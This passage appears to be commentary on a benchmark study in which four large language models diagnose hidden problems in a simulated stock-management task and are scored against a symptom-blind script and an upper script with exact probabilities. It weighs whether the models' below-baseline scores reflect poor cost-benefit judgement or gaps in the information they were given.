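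Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. On a scale where the symptom-blind script scores 0 and the upper script scores 1, their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, with two below zero. Those two models identified problems slightly faster than the others. They also ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, so they seem to have overspent on protection.

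Two of the four models failed to beat the symptom-blind script, which is good evidence that they lacked the skill of weighing the cost of a response against the loss it would prevent. The harness is a less likely explanation, because all four models worked under the same rules and prompt, and the other two beat the script. The task isn't trivial to script either, because Deb and Krishnan discarded simulated histories in which the two scripts cost nearly the same.

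However, they go too far in attributing the models' whole shortfall from the upper script to acting badly. That script knows the exact probabilities of each condition beginning and ending, while the models received only a verbal description. Lacking these probabilities doesn't excuse a score below zero, since the symptom-blind script doesn't use them either, but it may explain part of the gap between 0.62 and 1. Giving the models the same probability tables would show how much.
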